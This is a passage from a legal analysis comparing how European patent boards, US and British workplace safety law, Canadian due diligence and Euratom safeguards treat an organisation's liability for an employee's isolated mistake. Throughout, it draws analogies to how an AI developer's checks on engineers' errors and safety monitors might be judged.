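Large firms have objected that independent checking is too burdensome. In T 1465/07 the representative argued that only his secretary knew where the files were, so involving somebody else would go beyond what a reasonably organised attorney could manage. The board applied the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be appropriate and necessary for its aim and not to impose disproportionate burdens. It found that the representative could have compared the Monday and Tuesday lists himself in very little time. In its view, independent checking mostly moves a task from one person to another, and large firms can arrange this more easily than small ones.

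Due care can be read less strictly than the boards read it. The patent blog K's Law (2011) reports that a party in T 1962/08 asked whether the cross-check was mandatory or only a recommendation, citing a June 2000 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had explicitly denied the need for one. The board kept the rule. More recently, the Unified Patent Court, a separate court that hears patent disputes for many EU countries, has begun to interpret "all due care" for itself. In June 2025 its Hamburg division held that a party has generally taken the required care if it took all reasonable precautions, according to IPPT's *UPC CFI, LD Hamburg, 2 June 2025* (2025). The law firm D Young & Co thinks the court's local divisions are reluctant to adopt the EPO's test automatically. It is not yet clear whether applicants will find the new court easier to satisfy. A developer that wants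 to contest a cross-check requirement can at least cite courts that did not start from one.

### When the loss is irreversible

For many missed deadlines, an applicant can use a simpler remedy, further processing, so a representative may be able to leave monitoring those deadlines entirely to assistants. Missing an appeal deadline has no ordinary remedy, and the boards therefore demand more care with these deadlines. The EPO's *T 1149/11* (2011) illustrates the level of care they expect.

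The applicant was Murata, a Japanese electronics manufacturer. Its German patent firm sorted deadlines into "blue" ones, for internal file management, and critical "red" ones, which a partner checked. On 22 December 2010 a paralegal recorded an appeal deadline as 1 March 2011. The partner on duty saw that the correct date was 28 February and told her to change it and report back. Later that day she reported that she had changed it, but inexplicably she had not. Another attorney relied on the recorded date and filed the appeal on 1 March, one day late.

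Murata argued that the paralegal had handled thousands of deadlines without a mistake, that a partner periodically checked her work, and that another check would unduly burden a busy representative. The board agreed that she was well qualified and well instructed, and it had no objection to the check that caught the original error. It refused the request because nobody applied the same check to the correction. The board reasoned that anyone can mistype a date and that getting this one right was crucial for the applicant, so the partner had to verify the new entry regardless of what the paralegal told him.

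This result is demanding, since most careful people would ask a reliable colleague to report back, and the error was only one day. But the firm had already decided that red deadlines were too important to leave to one person, and it didn't follow that decision here. AI developers should probably expect similar reasoning when an engineer reports having fixed a faulty safeguard and nobody checks the fix.

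The gravity of the loss can raise the standard of care required before the mistake, but the applicant cannot rely on it afterwards to get a more lenient assessment. In T 1465/07 the representative argued that losing the application would be an extremely severe result for a short delay. The board replied that the severity of the loss could not make up for a failure to meet the conditions of Article 122, and that the number of days was irrelevant because otherwise the public could never be sure how many days late was too late.

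### Tasks too simple to need a second check

No cross-check is necessary for outgoing mail, even in a large firm and even when the letter is important. In T 836/09 the board reasoned that processing outgoing mail is straightforward and carries a low risk of error, unlike monitoring deadlines. Other boards have applied similar reasoning to faxes. In T 2253/13 an assistant faxed a document to the EPO on the last possible day and did not notice that the transmission had failed. The board excused the mistake, the EPO reports, because a representative may leave such a task to an assistant. In T 3029/18 the board said a representative may also leave the payment of a fee to an assistant after deciding the amount and the date.

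These cases are hard to reconcile fully with the Murata decision, since changing one date in a computer is also a straightforward step. One difference is that sending a fax finishes the job, while other people will rely on a date in a monitoring system for weeks without checking it again. A setting in a training run is much more like the date than the fax. An AI company that wanted to rely on T 836/09 would also have to show that errors of this kind were rare, and showing that anyone can do the task without special training would not be enough.

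### Choosing, instructing and supervising assistants

The cross-check is part of a broader set of duties. Since J 5/80 the boards have held that a representative may hand routine tasks to an assistant, and that the assistant's mistake does not count against the representative who chose a suitable person, gave proper instructions and exercised reasonable supervision. Under vicarious liability, the representative would be responsible for the assistant's mistake even after taking that care. The applicant, however, is responsible for the representative's own conduct, and the boards very rarely excuse a representative's personal mistake.

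The requirement to choose a suitable person is usually easy to meet. Someone who records deadlines does not need formal training as a patent attorney's assistant, provided that a trained person is available to give advice. In J 12/84, however, a representative let employees of another company sign for his registered mail, and the Legal Board found a lack of care because he could not supervise people who did not work for his firm.

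Instructions to assistants must be explicit. In T 198/16 the board rejected the argument that an assistant could work out from a notice of appeal that somebody also had to pay the appeal fee. In T 2450/16 the assistant had used the EPO's own filing software, but the board noted that the software was meant for people who already knew which documents to file. According to the EPO's summary, a good tool does not make up for missing instructions. Some tasks are also not routine, and the board held in the same case that the representative should not have left the preparation of the notice of appeal to the assistant.

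New staff need the most supervision. The Legal Board in J 3/88 called for systematic periodic checks on newly hired clerks during a training period of several months, even though the work was simple. Poor supervision of a new secretary was the other reason the London representative lost in T 1465/07. He had told her little more than to carry on as she had with her previous partner, and for more than two and a half months he did not check how she handled the backup diary. The board did not doubt her ability, but thought that if he did not train her, he should have checked her work more often at the start.

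Supervisors also cannot accept everything that staff tell them. In T 555/08, a representative relied on an assistant's oral statements that should have raised doubts, and the board treated the failure to question them as a failure of supervision. In T 2016/16, an attorney normally double-checked the recorded deadlines, but the board held that the representative still had to instruct and supervise the assistant who recorded them. By the same logic, an AI developer that reviews every settings change would still have to train the engineers who make the changes.

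### When several mistakes count as one

A firm with a proper cross-check misses a deadline only if at least two things go wrong, since the check should catch a single error. If "isolated" meant "single", a careful firm could never use the isolated-mistake excuse, and only applicants with no backup would benefit. The representative in T 1465/07 made this argument, but the board did not need to answer it, because a mistake in an unsatisfactory system rules out due care whether or not it is isolated.

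British Nuclear Fuels had put the same argument to another board in the EPO's *T 0448/00* (2001), which that board decided together with the company's parallel case, T 447/00. The company had failed to pay a third-year renewal fee on an application for a hazardous waste storage system. The EPO's examining division counted four mistakes:

1. When the application entered the European stage, nobody notified the outside agency that paid the company's renewal fees.
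2. The EPO later sent a notice that the fee was overdue, and nobody entered it in the diary.
3. The employee who did the cross-check confirmed that no diary entry was necessary.
4. The company's letter to the agency wrongly stated that it had already paid the third-year fee, so the agency paid only for the fourth year.

The examining division concluded that four mistakes could not, by definition, be isolated. The board disagreed, saying that the case law does not normally require a single error and that in some circumstances a chain of errors could well qualify as "isolated". This remark was an obiter dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it, so it carries less weight than a ruling. It is still the sensible reading, for the reason the company gave.

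The company still lost. Its representative, Mr C., had seen the overdue notice in July 1997 and understood that something had gone wrong. He asked the formalities officer, Mrs B., to find out what had happened, told her to send instructions to the agency and later accepted her word that all was well. He never looked at the diary or the letter. Mrs B. was away on the day the letter went out and a secretary signed it, but nothing suggested that Mr C. knew this. The board held that spot checks on an assistant are normally sufficient, but that a representative who knows of a deviation from the normal course has to intervene personally. Because Mr C. knew of one, the board no longer considered whether the mistake was isolated, only whether he had responded with enough care.

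This may be the most useful decision for an AI developer, because safety failures often come with some warning. If an engineer at the company in the hospital scenario had remarked on the third day that the monitor was unusually quiet, and a manager had replied "please look into it" and heard nothing more, the issue would be the manager's response, and the original typing error would hardly matter.

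*CLR III E 5.4.6 Second mistake by responsible person*, on xepc.eu, includes two later decisions that differ on whether a second mistake can be excused. In T 1815/15 a clerk cited the wrong paragraph of a rule in a letter to the EPO and so overlooked a surcharge. A second employee, who compared the EPO's communication with what the clerk had done, also missed the error. The board thought that the firm's monitoring would normally have caught it, and excused the second employee's failure as personal and isolated. In T 1325/15 the party argued that "an isolated mistake" had to cover a combination of mistakes, as British Nuclear Fuels had. The board rejected the argument and held that a satisfactory system does not relieve representatives of their duty to take care over the steps they perform within it.

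The facts explain much of the difference. The patent blog Just Patent Law (2016) reports that in T 1325/15 nobody recorded the deadline because a clerk did not recognise the EPO's decision as a decision, since it lacked the usual text of the articles on appeals. The board thought that an assistant should have instructions good enough to recognise such a document anyway, which makes the clerk's error look like a gap in the firm's training. In T 1815/15 two people each made one ordinary slip, in a firm whose arrangements the board found adequate. It also seems to matter whether the same person fails twice. In T 808/03 the board refused to find an isolated mistake because the person responsible made another error when processing the reminder that should have led to the first being corrected.

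Even a repeated mistake can count as isolated, though. In J 31/90 a secretary made the same omission three times in five weeks, and the Legal Board treated it as one error. There was evidence that she was ill and under severe stress because of her husband's illness, so the three omissions had one cause. The number of mistakes therefore matters less than whether each person's error had its own innocent explanation and whether anyone who could have stopped the sequence knew it had begun.

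### How fully an applicant must explain

A careful applicant can still lose by explaining too little. A recent example is T 1874/23, covered in Just Patent Law's *T 1874/23* (2025). A German firm represented an individual applicant in the United States, with two American attorneys in between. The EPO refused the application, but the refusal was never recorded in the docket (the deadline record) of the attorney closest to the client. According to the request for re-establishment, his paralegal had not entered the deadline or told him about it because of an isolated error.

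The board rejected the request based on the applicant's own account of the facts. The applicant had not described any supervision of the paralegal, any check independent of the docketing system, or any reason why such a check had failed here, and there was no statement from the paralegal. As the blog notes, she also appears to have missed a reminder six weeks after the original email, which does not fit well with a single error.

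The board did not ask for the missing information, and it refused to hold the oral hearing that the applicant had requested. It relied on the principle of *Eventualmaxime*, under which a party must put forward all its grounds and evidence at once. According to the EPO's abstract, a party may add facts and evidence later only if the original request was complete in substance, and only within the framework of that request. A hearing could not cure a request that left out the essential facts, so the board saw no purpose in holding one.

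Just Patent Law objects that a board can always think of one more thing the applicant did not mention about its due care, and that the applicant should therefore have a chance to answer, as long as it does not switch to a different excuse. The criticism has some force, and the boards have not always been so strict. Motorola's original request contained no evidence about its payment system, but the Legal Board asked for some and accepted affidavits and further correspondence on appeal. In T 549/24, which involved a deceitful assistant, new evidence on appeal helped to persuade the board that the applicant had monitored its deadlines properly. On the other hand, an applicant knows its own office better than anyone, and the request in T 1874/23 contained almost nothing about the system, which is a larger gap than a missing detail.

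Anyone who wants to rely on an isolated mistake should describe the system and the failure together. A board wants to know who should have caught the error, how, and why that person missed it on this occasion. A company can answer these questions within two months only if it kept records while the system was still working and the person who made the error is willing to explain what happened.

### What the test protects

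Article 122 exists to spare people the harsh consequences of missing a deadline. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest tribunal, explained in G 1/86 that these often include an irrevocable loss of rights, which is particularly harsh on someone who was not at fault. The boards weigh that hardship against legal certainty, because competitors need to know whether a patent still exists. Competitors also have some protection, since a business that in good faith started using the invention after the right lapsed, and before the EPO announced its return, may continue without paying.

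So the person who asks for the excuse is also the person who suffers if the boards refuse it. This explains features of the test that would look strange elsewhere. A board can exempt a small office from the cross-check because the extra work would be a heavy burden, and if the office then fails, the loss falls on its own client. The board in the Murata case demanded more care because the loss to Murata was irreversible. The boards have not had to decide under Article 122 how much checking a small office owes to strangers whom its mistakes could injure.

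A client who loses a patent because its attorney missed a deadline may sue the attorney for compensation, and a court would decide that claim under the law of negligence or contract. Even a successful request under Article 122 restores only the patent right. It does not settle whether the attorney was careless towards the client, and the boards cannot award compensation.

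## Workplace safety tests for employee error in the United States and Britain

Workplace safety law applies an idea like the patent office's to employers whose staff put people in danger, and their position is much closer to an AI developer's. American law gives the employer a defence with four elements. British law makes the employer's precautions part of the definition of its duty, not a separate defence.

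### The American defence of unpreventable employee misconduct

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and issues citations, which are formal notices that an employer has broken a safety rule, usually with a proposed fine. An employer can contest a citation before an administrative law judge, then before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (an independent tribunal), and finally in a federal appeals court.

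The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employees to follow safety rules but provides no penalty for those who do not, according to the *Field Operations Manual*, OSHA's handbook for inspectors. If a worker takes a risk that the employer has forbidden, OSHA can therefore act only against the employer.

The employer's usual answer is unpreventable employee misconduct, which the manual also lists as an "isolated event". In most jurisdictions, according to OSHA, the employer must prove four things:

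1. It had a work rule adequate to prevent the violation.
2. It communicated the rule effectively to its employees.
3. It had methods for discovering violations.
4. It enforced the rule effectively when it discovered violations.

In OSHA's example, an inspector sees a table saw without its guard, and somebody reattaches the guard while the inspector watches. The inspector should find out who removed the guard and why, how long people had used the saw without it, and whether a supervisor was nearby. The inspector should also find out whether the employer had a rule requiring the guard, how it told staff about the rule, whether it monitored compliance, and how it responded to breaches it found.

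In judging the defence, the Commission mainly examines the employer's safety practices, as IndustryWeek's *Avoiding OSHA Citations* explains. An employee's confession is therefore of limited help. Safety News Alert reports that one employer, appealing over an unprotected trench, relied on a worker's testimony that he had made "a mistake, a big mistake". The testimony confirms that the worker erred but proves none of the defence's four elements. Written rules alone are not enough either. JD Supra describes an October 2022 case in which the Commission rejected the defence although the contractor's safety manual contained adequate rules.

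The defence works best for deliberate violations and is harder to use for a slip, because no work rule can stop a person from mistyping a number. The company in the hospital scenario would have to identify a rule that would have caught the typing error, such as approval by a second engineer, and show that the engineer skipped it. If the engineer followed every rule and the error still got through, the rules were probably inadequate, and the company would fail on the first element.

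### Evidence that the employer enforced its rules

Two employers with sensible rules lost their cases because they could not prove they enforced those rules. The first, Angel Brothers, was installing a concrete drainage pipe beside a road in LaPorte, Texas. For two days the crew guarded against cave-ins by benching the excavation, or cutting its sides into steps. The work was about to come too close to the street for benching, so the safety manager told the foreman, Salvador Vidal, to use a trench box, a frame whose walls hold back the soil.

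The next day Vidal let a crew member, Salvador Fonseca, work in the trench without a box. Fonseca needed only ten to fifteen minutes, and installing the box would have taken longer and blocked an intersection. An OSHA inspector happened to visit while Fonseca was in the trench.

The Commission accepted that Angel Brothers Enterprises had suitable rules and took steps to discover violations, but found, on what it called a "close question", that the company had not proved that it enforced the rules effectively. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that finding and a $35,000 penalty for a wilful violation by two judges to one in *Angel Brothers Enterprises, Limited v. Martin Walsh* (2021).

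The company performed more than a thousand excavations a year. Its director of safety said that it routinely disciplined and even dismissed people for breaking the rules, but it could document only two cases of discipline, both after OSHA had found the problem. Its field safety manager testified that he "frequently" found irregularities at excavation sites. The day before the inspection, he had found a pile of soil too close to the edge at Vidal's site, and nobody was disciplined for it.

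Judge Edith Jones, who dissented, considered the company's record excellent because it had received four citations for trenching violations in 6,000 to 7,000 excavations over five years. The majority replied that OSHA had found those four violations in only five inspections, and that it was statistically implausible for the company to have broken the rules only when OSHA was looking.

The arithmetic supports the majority. If the company had broken the rules in just four of 6,000 excavations, and inspectors had chosen sites at random, the chance of finding violations on at least four of five visits would have been about one in a trillion. Inspectors do not choose sites at random. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2024), OSHA cited another contractor after its area director passed a site in Austin and saw what looked like an employee in an unprotected trench. But even if the sites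 OSHA visited were a hundred times likelier than average to have a violation, the chance would still be about one in 10,000. One could draw the same inference about an AI developer whose recorded corrections all followed complaints from outsiders.

Jones was more persuasive about Fonseca. The majority faulted the company for not disciplining him, though it had warned Vidal, because its rules required Fonseca to refuse the work. The company believed he had feared retaliation if he disobeyed his foreman. Jones wrote that punishing him would "hardly change human nature in the trenches", and she was probably right. The company's lack of records from its own inspections is a better reason for the result.

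The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission had already insisted on such records in April 2020, in *Secretary of Labor v. Cooper/T. Smith Corporation*. The employer repaired ships in Mobile, Alabama, with about 35 staff. In June 2016 a supervisor and a fitter were replacing part of a ladder inside a barge's holding tank, more than five feet above the floor and without fall protection. Materials for a scaffold lay ready beside the tank. The supervisor fell eight or nine feet and suffered multiple serious injuries.

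An administrative law judge accepted the misconduct defence. The company had a disciplinary policy with escalating penalties, and the judge believed its explanation that it had no disciplinary records because there had been no earlier violations. The Commission reversed the judge and imposed the proposed penalty of $4,900, because an employer has to prove that it enforced its rules before the incident.

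The company produced ten disciplinary records from 2016. Nine dated from after the accident, and the other was for damaging a mat by burning on top of it, which was not a safety matter. Supervisors had responded to earlier safety infractions with unrecorded oral reprimands, although company policy required a written note of even a verbal warning. The Commission said that oral reprimands alone are enough only in rare cases, where the employer has a long and nearly unblemished record despite frequent opportunities for violations.

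The company's response to the accident further weakened its case. The safety director scolded the fitter but kept no record of it, and the company promoted the fitter to supervisor less than three weeks after the violation. Eight months later, the company still had not disciplined the injured supervisor because it wanted him to recover first. The Commission found this delay understandable, but noted that the employers it had excused for such delays could all document earlier discipline.

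Like the patent office boards, the Commission gives little weight to an untested claim that nothing had gone wrong before. Unlike them, it looks mainly for warnings, suspensions and dismissals as better evidence. This emphasis suits AI development badly, because a reprimand may deter an engineer from skipping an approval but does little to prevent a slip. Some software companies also review failures without blaming anyone, so that staff will report their errors. Such a company might have a detailed record of faults and repairs but no reprimands. A tribunal could reasonably count the repairs as enforcement, because OSHA's statement of the four elements does not limit enforcement to punishment. But the decisions mostly concern discipline, so a developer would have to argue for that reading.

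### Employer knowledge and the burden of proof

An employer can also contest a citation by denying that it knew about the hazard. To prove any violation, OSHA must show that a safety standard applied, that the employer did not comply with it, that an employee had access to the danger, and that the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. *OSHA FAQ Series Unpreventable Employee Misconduct Defense*, from the human resources association SHRM, explains that OSHA must prove the employer's knowledge, whereas the employer must prove every element of the misconduct defence.

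If a worker takes the guard off a table saw five minutes before an inspector arrives, OSHA would struggle to prove that the employer could have known, unless a supervisor was there. If the guard had been off for three weeks, an ordinary inspection would have revealed it, and the employer would need the misconduct defence. The nine-day silence in the hospital scenario is closer to the three-week case.

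Business Insurance's *OSHA citation vacated in railcar unloading injury case* reports that a judge threw out a citation even though heavy boxes had clearly exposed employees to a serious hazard. Supervisors had inspected the railcar before unloading and found that the pallets had shifted but were standing upright. The company won without needing a disciplinary record, because the judge held that OSHA had not proved that the company knew, or should have known, that the load was unstable, or that further feasible precautions would have materially reduced the danger.

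Courts normally attribute a supervisor's knowledge to the employer, so Angel Brothers knew about the trench because Vidal did. The appeals courts disagree about whether to do so when the supervisor personally commits the violation. The Fifth Circuit attributes the knowledge only if the supervisor's misconduct was foreseeable, because otherwise the supervisor's act would establish both the violation and the employer's knowledge of it. The Sixth and Seventh Circuits attribute it automatically.

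Courts also disagree about who must prove that misconduct was unpreventable. The First Circuit, like the Commission, requires the employer to prove all four elements of the defence. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, requires the government to disprove the defence if a supervisor broke the rule.

A Delaware company tried to use that difference in *Daisy Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (D.C. Circuit, 2013). The judges thought that under their precedents the employer probably bore the burden of proof, but they left the question open because Daisy would lose under either rule. Its foreman and operations manager had both seen employees working in an unsecured trench and done nothing, and the foreman had seen Daisy workers in unprotected trenches before. The court upheld the $56,000 penalty.

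The burden of proof made no difference there because the evidence was so clear. A developer that wants to use the misconduct defence as a model should expect to have to prove it.

### Reasonable practicability in Britain

Section 2 of the British *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the safety of its employees at work, and section 3 requires it to run its business so that other people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaching either is a crime even if nobody is injured, because exposure to the risk is enough. Section 3 fits the hospital scenario better because the patients did not work for the AI company. Its wording might cover a developer in Britain, though the main decisions concern work such as gas fitting and chemical maintenance.

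*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) established the meaning of "reasonably practicable". Mondaq's *Health And Safety At Work* (2007) describes the test as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. An employer may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The British test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence. In the earlier example, a third review of each settings change was worth $10. If it cost $50, an American company could skip it without being negligent. A British employer would have to show that five to one is a gross disproportion, and *Edwards* does not set a minimum ratio.

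Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This is unusual in a criminal case, and an MP asked the government in 1975 to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. According to *Health and safety breaches (proof)* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister, Harold Walker, refused, partly because an employer that was doing its duty would already have considered which precautions were practicable. His reasoning applies well to an AI developer, which knows far more than any prosecutor about the checks it considered and why it rejected some of them.

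### Nelson and the careless gas fitters

In the 1990s it was unclear whether one junior employee's carelessness made a company guilty under these sections. In *R v British Steel* (1995), a worker had died in a badly managed operation to move a steel platform. The Court of Appeal held that a company could not avoid liability by showing that its senior management had taken care. It declined to apply the "directing mind" reasoning of *Tesco v Nattrass*, a consumer protection case. In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets* (1997), a store manager fell to his death down a lift shaft. The court held the company liable for failures by store management, but left open what would happen if only a more junior employee had been careless.

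In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales heard appeals by a company that installed and serviced gas appliances. Nelson had between 800 and 900 fitters, its own training centre and no earlier convictions. Two of its appeals were about work that a fitter had done badly.

In October 1995, Nelson's fitters installed a cooker in Petersfield and left a leaking joint in the pipework behind it, which a pressure test would have revealed. The householders smelled gas the same day and called the emergency number. In Swindon, a fitter called Brennan disconnected a dangerous gas fire, as his supervisor had instructed, but did not seal the pipe. The prosecution accepted that the fitters had proper training, certificates, instructions and equipment, so the appeals isolated the question of the employer's liability for a fitter's error unusually well.

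Nelson first argued that a fitter's negligent act was not part of how it conducted its business. The court rejected this. The House of Lords had already held, in a case about the chemical company Associated Octel, that section 3 could cover repairs by an outside contractor, so it plainly covered the daily work of Nelson's own fitters. The bad work had also put the householders at risk. Nelson was therefore guilty unless it could prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

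The prosecution argued that Nelson could never prove it had done everything reasonably practicable, because it had chosen to act through a fitter who had omitted an easy precaution. The court disagreed, holding that a fitter's carelessness "does not of itself preclude the employer" from proving this. To protect the public, the court held, it was enough to require the employer to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to give the fitter skill and instruction, a safe system of work, adequate supervision and safe equipment. The court added that careless fitters were themselves liable to prosecution.

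The Swindon judge had told the jury that the breakdown could be the fault of "the lowliest employee", and that a company could not escape responsibility by delegating its duty to a fitter. That direction made the company guilty if Brennan had left the pipe open, so the court quashed the conviction. The Petersfield judge had properly asked the jury whether Nelson had done all that was reasonably practicable. The jury was not persuaded that it had, and the court upheld that conviction and its £250 fine.

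*Nelson* is therefore less generous to employers than its most quoted sentence suggests. The court decided that an employer may try to prove its case even if an employee was careless. The one jury that had considered the question properly had convicted, even though the fitters were well trained.

The court in *Nelson* did not require a second person to check the work, although the patent office boards would require this in a large firm. A jury could still decide that a second check was reasonably practicable. Sending a second fitter to every house would be expensive, but a second engineer can check a changed setting in minutes, so *Nelson* probably helps an AI developer less than it helps a gas company.

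### Regulation 21 and the lighting tower

A year later the government tried to close even this opening. Regulation 21 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* bars an employer from relying on a defence in criminal proceedings "by reason of any act or default of" an employee, or of a person appointed to help it with safety. *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the regulation responded to a perceived failure to implement a European directive, and that its wide wording was also meant to reverse *Nelson*. Most commentators believed it had done so.

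The test came after two deaths on 16 January 2002. Fred Cook and John Crimmins worked for Hatton Traffic Management (HTM) and had to move a mobile lighting tower out of the way of road resurfacing. The accepted practice was to lower the lights, retract the stabilisers and tow the tower behind a van. The two men moved it with the lights still raised, hit overhead power lines and were electrocuted. They were experienced and under no time pressure. Their training and the signs on the towers had warned them against this, and neither side at the trial could explain why they did it.

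In *R v HTM* (2006), the company wanted to tell the jury that it had trained its workers properly and could not have foreseen what they did. The prosecution objected that foreseeability was irrelevant and that Regulation 21 barred the argument. The Court of Appeal ruled for the company on both points.

The court reasoned that foreseeability is relevant because the *Edwards* test has to weigh the likelihood of the accident, and an employer is required to do less about a remote risk. It also reasoned that Regulation 21 bars only defences, while "so far as is reasonably practicable" is part of the duty itself. An employer that has done everything reasonably practicable has therefore not breached the duty and does not need a defence. The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal.

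The reasoning about Regulation 21 is somewhat artificial. An accused employer must prove reasonable practicability just as it would have to prove a defence, and the judges in *Nelson* had repeatedly called it one. But the prosecution's reading would have made employers criminally liable for acts they had no reasonable way to prevent, and would have made the Act's words "so far as is reasonably practicable" nearly meaningless whenever an employee was at fault. Regulation 21 is still in force and presumably still matters for safety duties that do not contain those words.

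HTM still had to persuade a jury. CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined* reports that the judge identified four factors: whether there was an appreciable risk, how likely it was, how existing precautions addressed it, and how effective and costly further precautions would have been. The jury unanimously acquitted the company in February 2008.

CMS attributes the acquittal to the men's actions being inexplicable. An employer should expect its staff to take shortcuts that benefit them, but dragging a three-quarter-tonne tower 15 metres was harder than lowering it and driving it away.

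The foreman in *Angel Brothers* took the kind of shortcut that an employer should expect, because leaving out the trench box saved time and kept an intersection open. An engineer who skips an approval at three in the morning would be taking the same kind of shortcut. A typing error does not benefit the person who makes it, but it is also predictable, because people who enter thousands of values will sometimes enter a wrong one. *HTM* is therefore of little help with the most ordinary errors in AI development. CMS expected the appeal ruling to change the outcome of only a few cases anyway, because prosecutors can usually prove management failings that came before the employee's error.

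A convicted employer may still receive a lighter sentence if the failure was an individual's error. In 2006, in an appeal by the engineering company Balfour Beatty over the Hatfield rail crash, the Court of Appeal said that a deterrent sentence is inappropriate where the fault lay with an individual rather than the management system. This did not help Balfour Beatty, because the court found a serious failure of management. The court still reduced the company's fine to £7.5 million, to keep it in proportion to the fine on the rail company Railtrack.

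### The Canadian defence of due diligence

Canada has a version of the idea that is not limited to workplaces. Ontario prosecuted the city of Sault Ste. Marie, which had hired a company to dispose of its refuse, for polluting water. Courts had tended to recognise only two kinds of offence. For true crimes, the prosecution had to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. For "absolute liability" offences, it had to prove only the prohibited act, however careful the defendant had been.

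In *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a middle category for offences that protect public welfare. The prosecution must prove the act, and the defendant is acquitted if it proves it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call these offences "strict liability", although in most other contexts the term means that taking care is no defence.

Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, gave several reasons for allowing the defence. He found no evidence that absolute liability made people more careful, as its supporters claimed, and doubted that anyone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more. Supporters also claimed that it saved court time, but Dickson answered that judges hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway, so they might as well hear it when deciding guilt. His main objection was that convicting blameless people violates basic principles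 of criminal responsibility.

When an employee committed the act, the employer must have established "a proper system" to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to ensure that the system worked effectively, according to the judgment as quoted by Alexi, a legal research service. In a corporation, the directing minds must have taken this care, so a junior employee's slip does not by itself defeat the defence. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the city had not presented evidence of due diligence.

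Many organisations whose written procedures look sound would fail the second part because they don't check that the procedures are carried out. The London attorney in T 1465/07 would have failed it because he did not notice that his secretary was skipping the weekly comparison of lists. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it designed a daily test of its monitor but never confirmed that the test was running.

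### What each test demands as proof

| Test | Who must prove it | What they must prove | What mattered in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US misconduct defence | The employer in most courts; the government in the Third Circuit if a supervisor broke the rule | An adequate rule, communication, methods for discovering violations and effective enforcement | Written records of discipline from before the incident |
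| US employer knowledge | The government | That the employer knew of the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence | Supervisors' knowledge; inspections before the accident |
| British reasonable practicability | The employer | That doing more was not reasonably practicable | Training, instructions and warnings; how foreseeable the employee's act was |
| Canadian due diligence | The defendant | A proper system and reasonable steps to make it work | Care taken by the company's directing minds |
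| European Patent Office test | The applicant | A normally satisfactory system and an isolated mistake | An independent cross-check in a large firm; supervision of assistants |

These differences could change the result for an AI developer. A company might have a strict approval rule, audit its engineers every month and have disciplined several for skipping approvals, but require only the shift manager's signature for each change. If an engineer forges the signature, the company has a fair chance under the American test because it can document all four elements. A British court would ask why the company did not use software that blocks a change until a second person logs in and approves it, since that would cost very little.

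A company that had installed that software two months earlier, tested it thoroughly and never caught anyone trying to get around it would have almost no enforcement record. It would struggle before the American Commission, which would want to see what the company did about other safety violations. The company would have a better case in Britain or Canada, where good design and testing can count without a history of discipline.

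The company in the hospital scenario would probably lose under all of these tests. It had no way to detect that its monitor had stopped receiving data, so the American defence would fail on the third element. In Britain it would have to prove that an automatic alert for missing data was not reasonably practicable, although such an alert is cheap and the potential harm was severe. A Canadian court would find that it had done nothing to make sure the monitor was working, and a patent office board would find that the second check was missing.

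## How dangerous work narrows the excuse

Most of the cases so far concerned a lost patent or an accident that hurt one or two workers. In industries where a mistake could hurt thousands of people, regulators demand more checks and give less credit for a clean record. In 1990, a German nuclear company received the second most severe sanction available for an honest mistake, even though it had a very good record and reported the mistake within a day of learning of it.

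### The uranium in the "empty" containers

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF Lingen) made nuclear fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. Its parent company in Richland, Washington, regularly sent it uranium, and ANF Lingen returned the empty containers. According to the European Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the plant had around 200 employees, had received over 350 consignments since 1979, and had never made an error like this one.

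According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), staff moved a pallet out of storage on 8 May 1990 to remove one box of uranium pellets. The pallet carried two containers with two boxes in each, so three full boxes remained. They weighed about 147 kilograms and held uranium enriched to 2.7% and 3.95%, which are normal levels for reactor fuel. Somebody then left the pallet outside, near the storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it.

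Three days later the plant was preparing 72 empty containers for Richland, and another employee loaded the forgotten pallet onto the lorry with them. The employee in charge noticed that the containers on that pallet had labels warning of radioactive material. He assumed they were empty because of where they had been standing, so he replaced the labels with ones marking the containers as empty.

An ordinary haulage company drove the load to Luxembourg airport that evening. It flew to Seattle the next day and reached Richland by road on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. The seals showed that nobody had taken any of it. The boxes had been gone for four days without the plant in Lingen noticing. ANF Lingen told the Commission on 16 May. Both sides later agreed that the shipment had posed no radiation risk to staff or the environment.

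The warning labels were the plant's last chance to catch the error. The employee saw them but overrode them because he trusted the pallet's location, which his colleague had got wrong. In the patent office's terms, his check was not independent. A radiation meter would have provided an independent check, since its reading doesn't depend on where somebody left the pallet. An AI developer would have the same problem if an on-call engineer dismissed an alert because the dashboard mistakenly listed the run as a harmless test.

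### The Commission's reasons and the sanction

The Commission enforces the safeguards of the Euratom Treaty, which are meant to stop anyone diverting civil nuclear material to other uses. A plant has to record every change in its stock and notify the Commission before it exports any material. ANF Lingen had done neither for the three boxes, so it had broken the rules however careful it had been, and its good faith could affect only the sanction.

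The Commission accepted that nobody had acted intentionally and noted that a full inventory had found a difference of only about 0.1% between the plant's books and its actual stock. It still called the infringement serious, because the rules were essential and the quantity of uranium was significant. It blamed negligence by individuals and by the organisation, and thought the lack of back-up verification had largely made that negligence possible.

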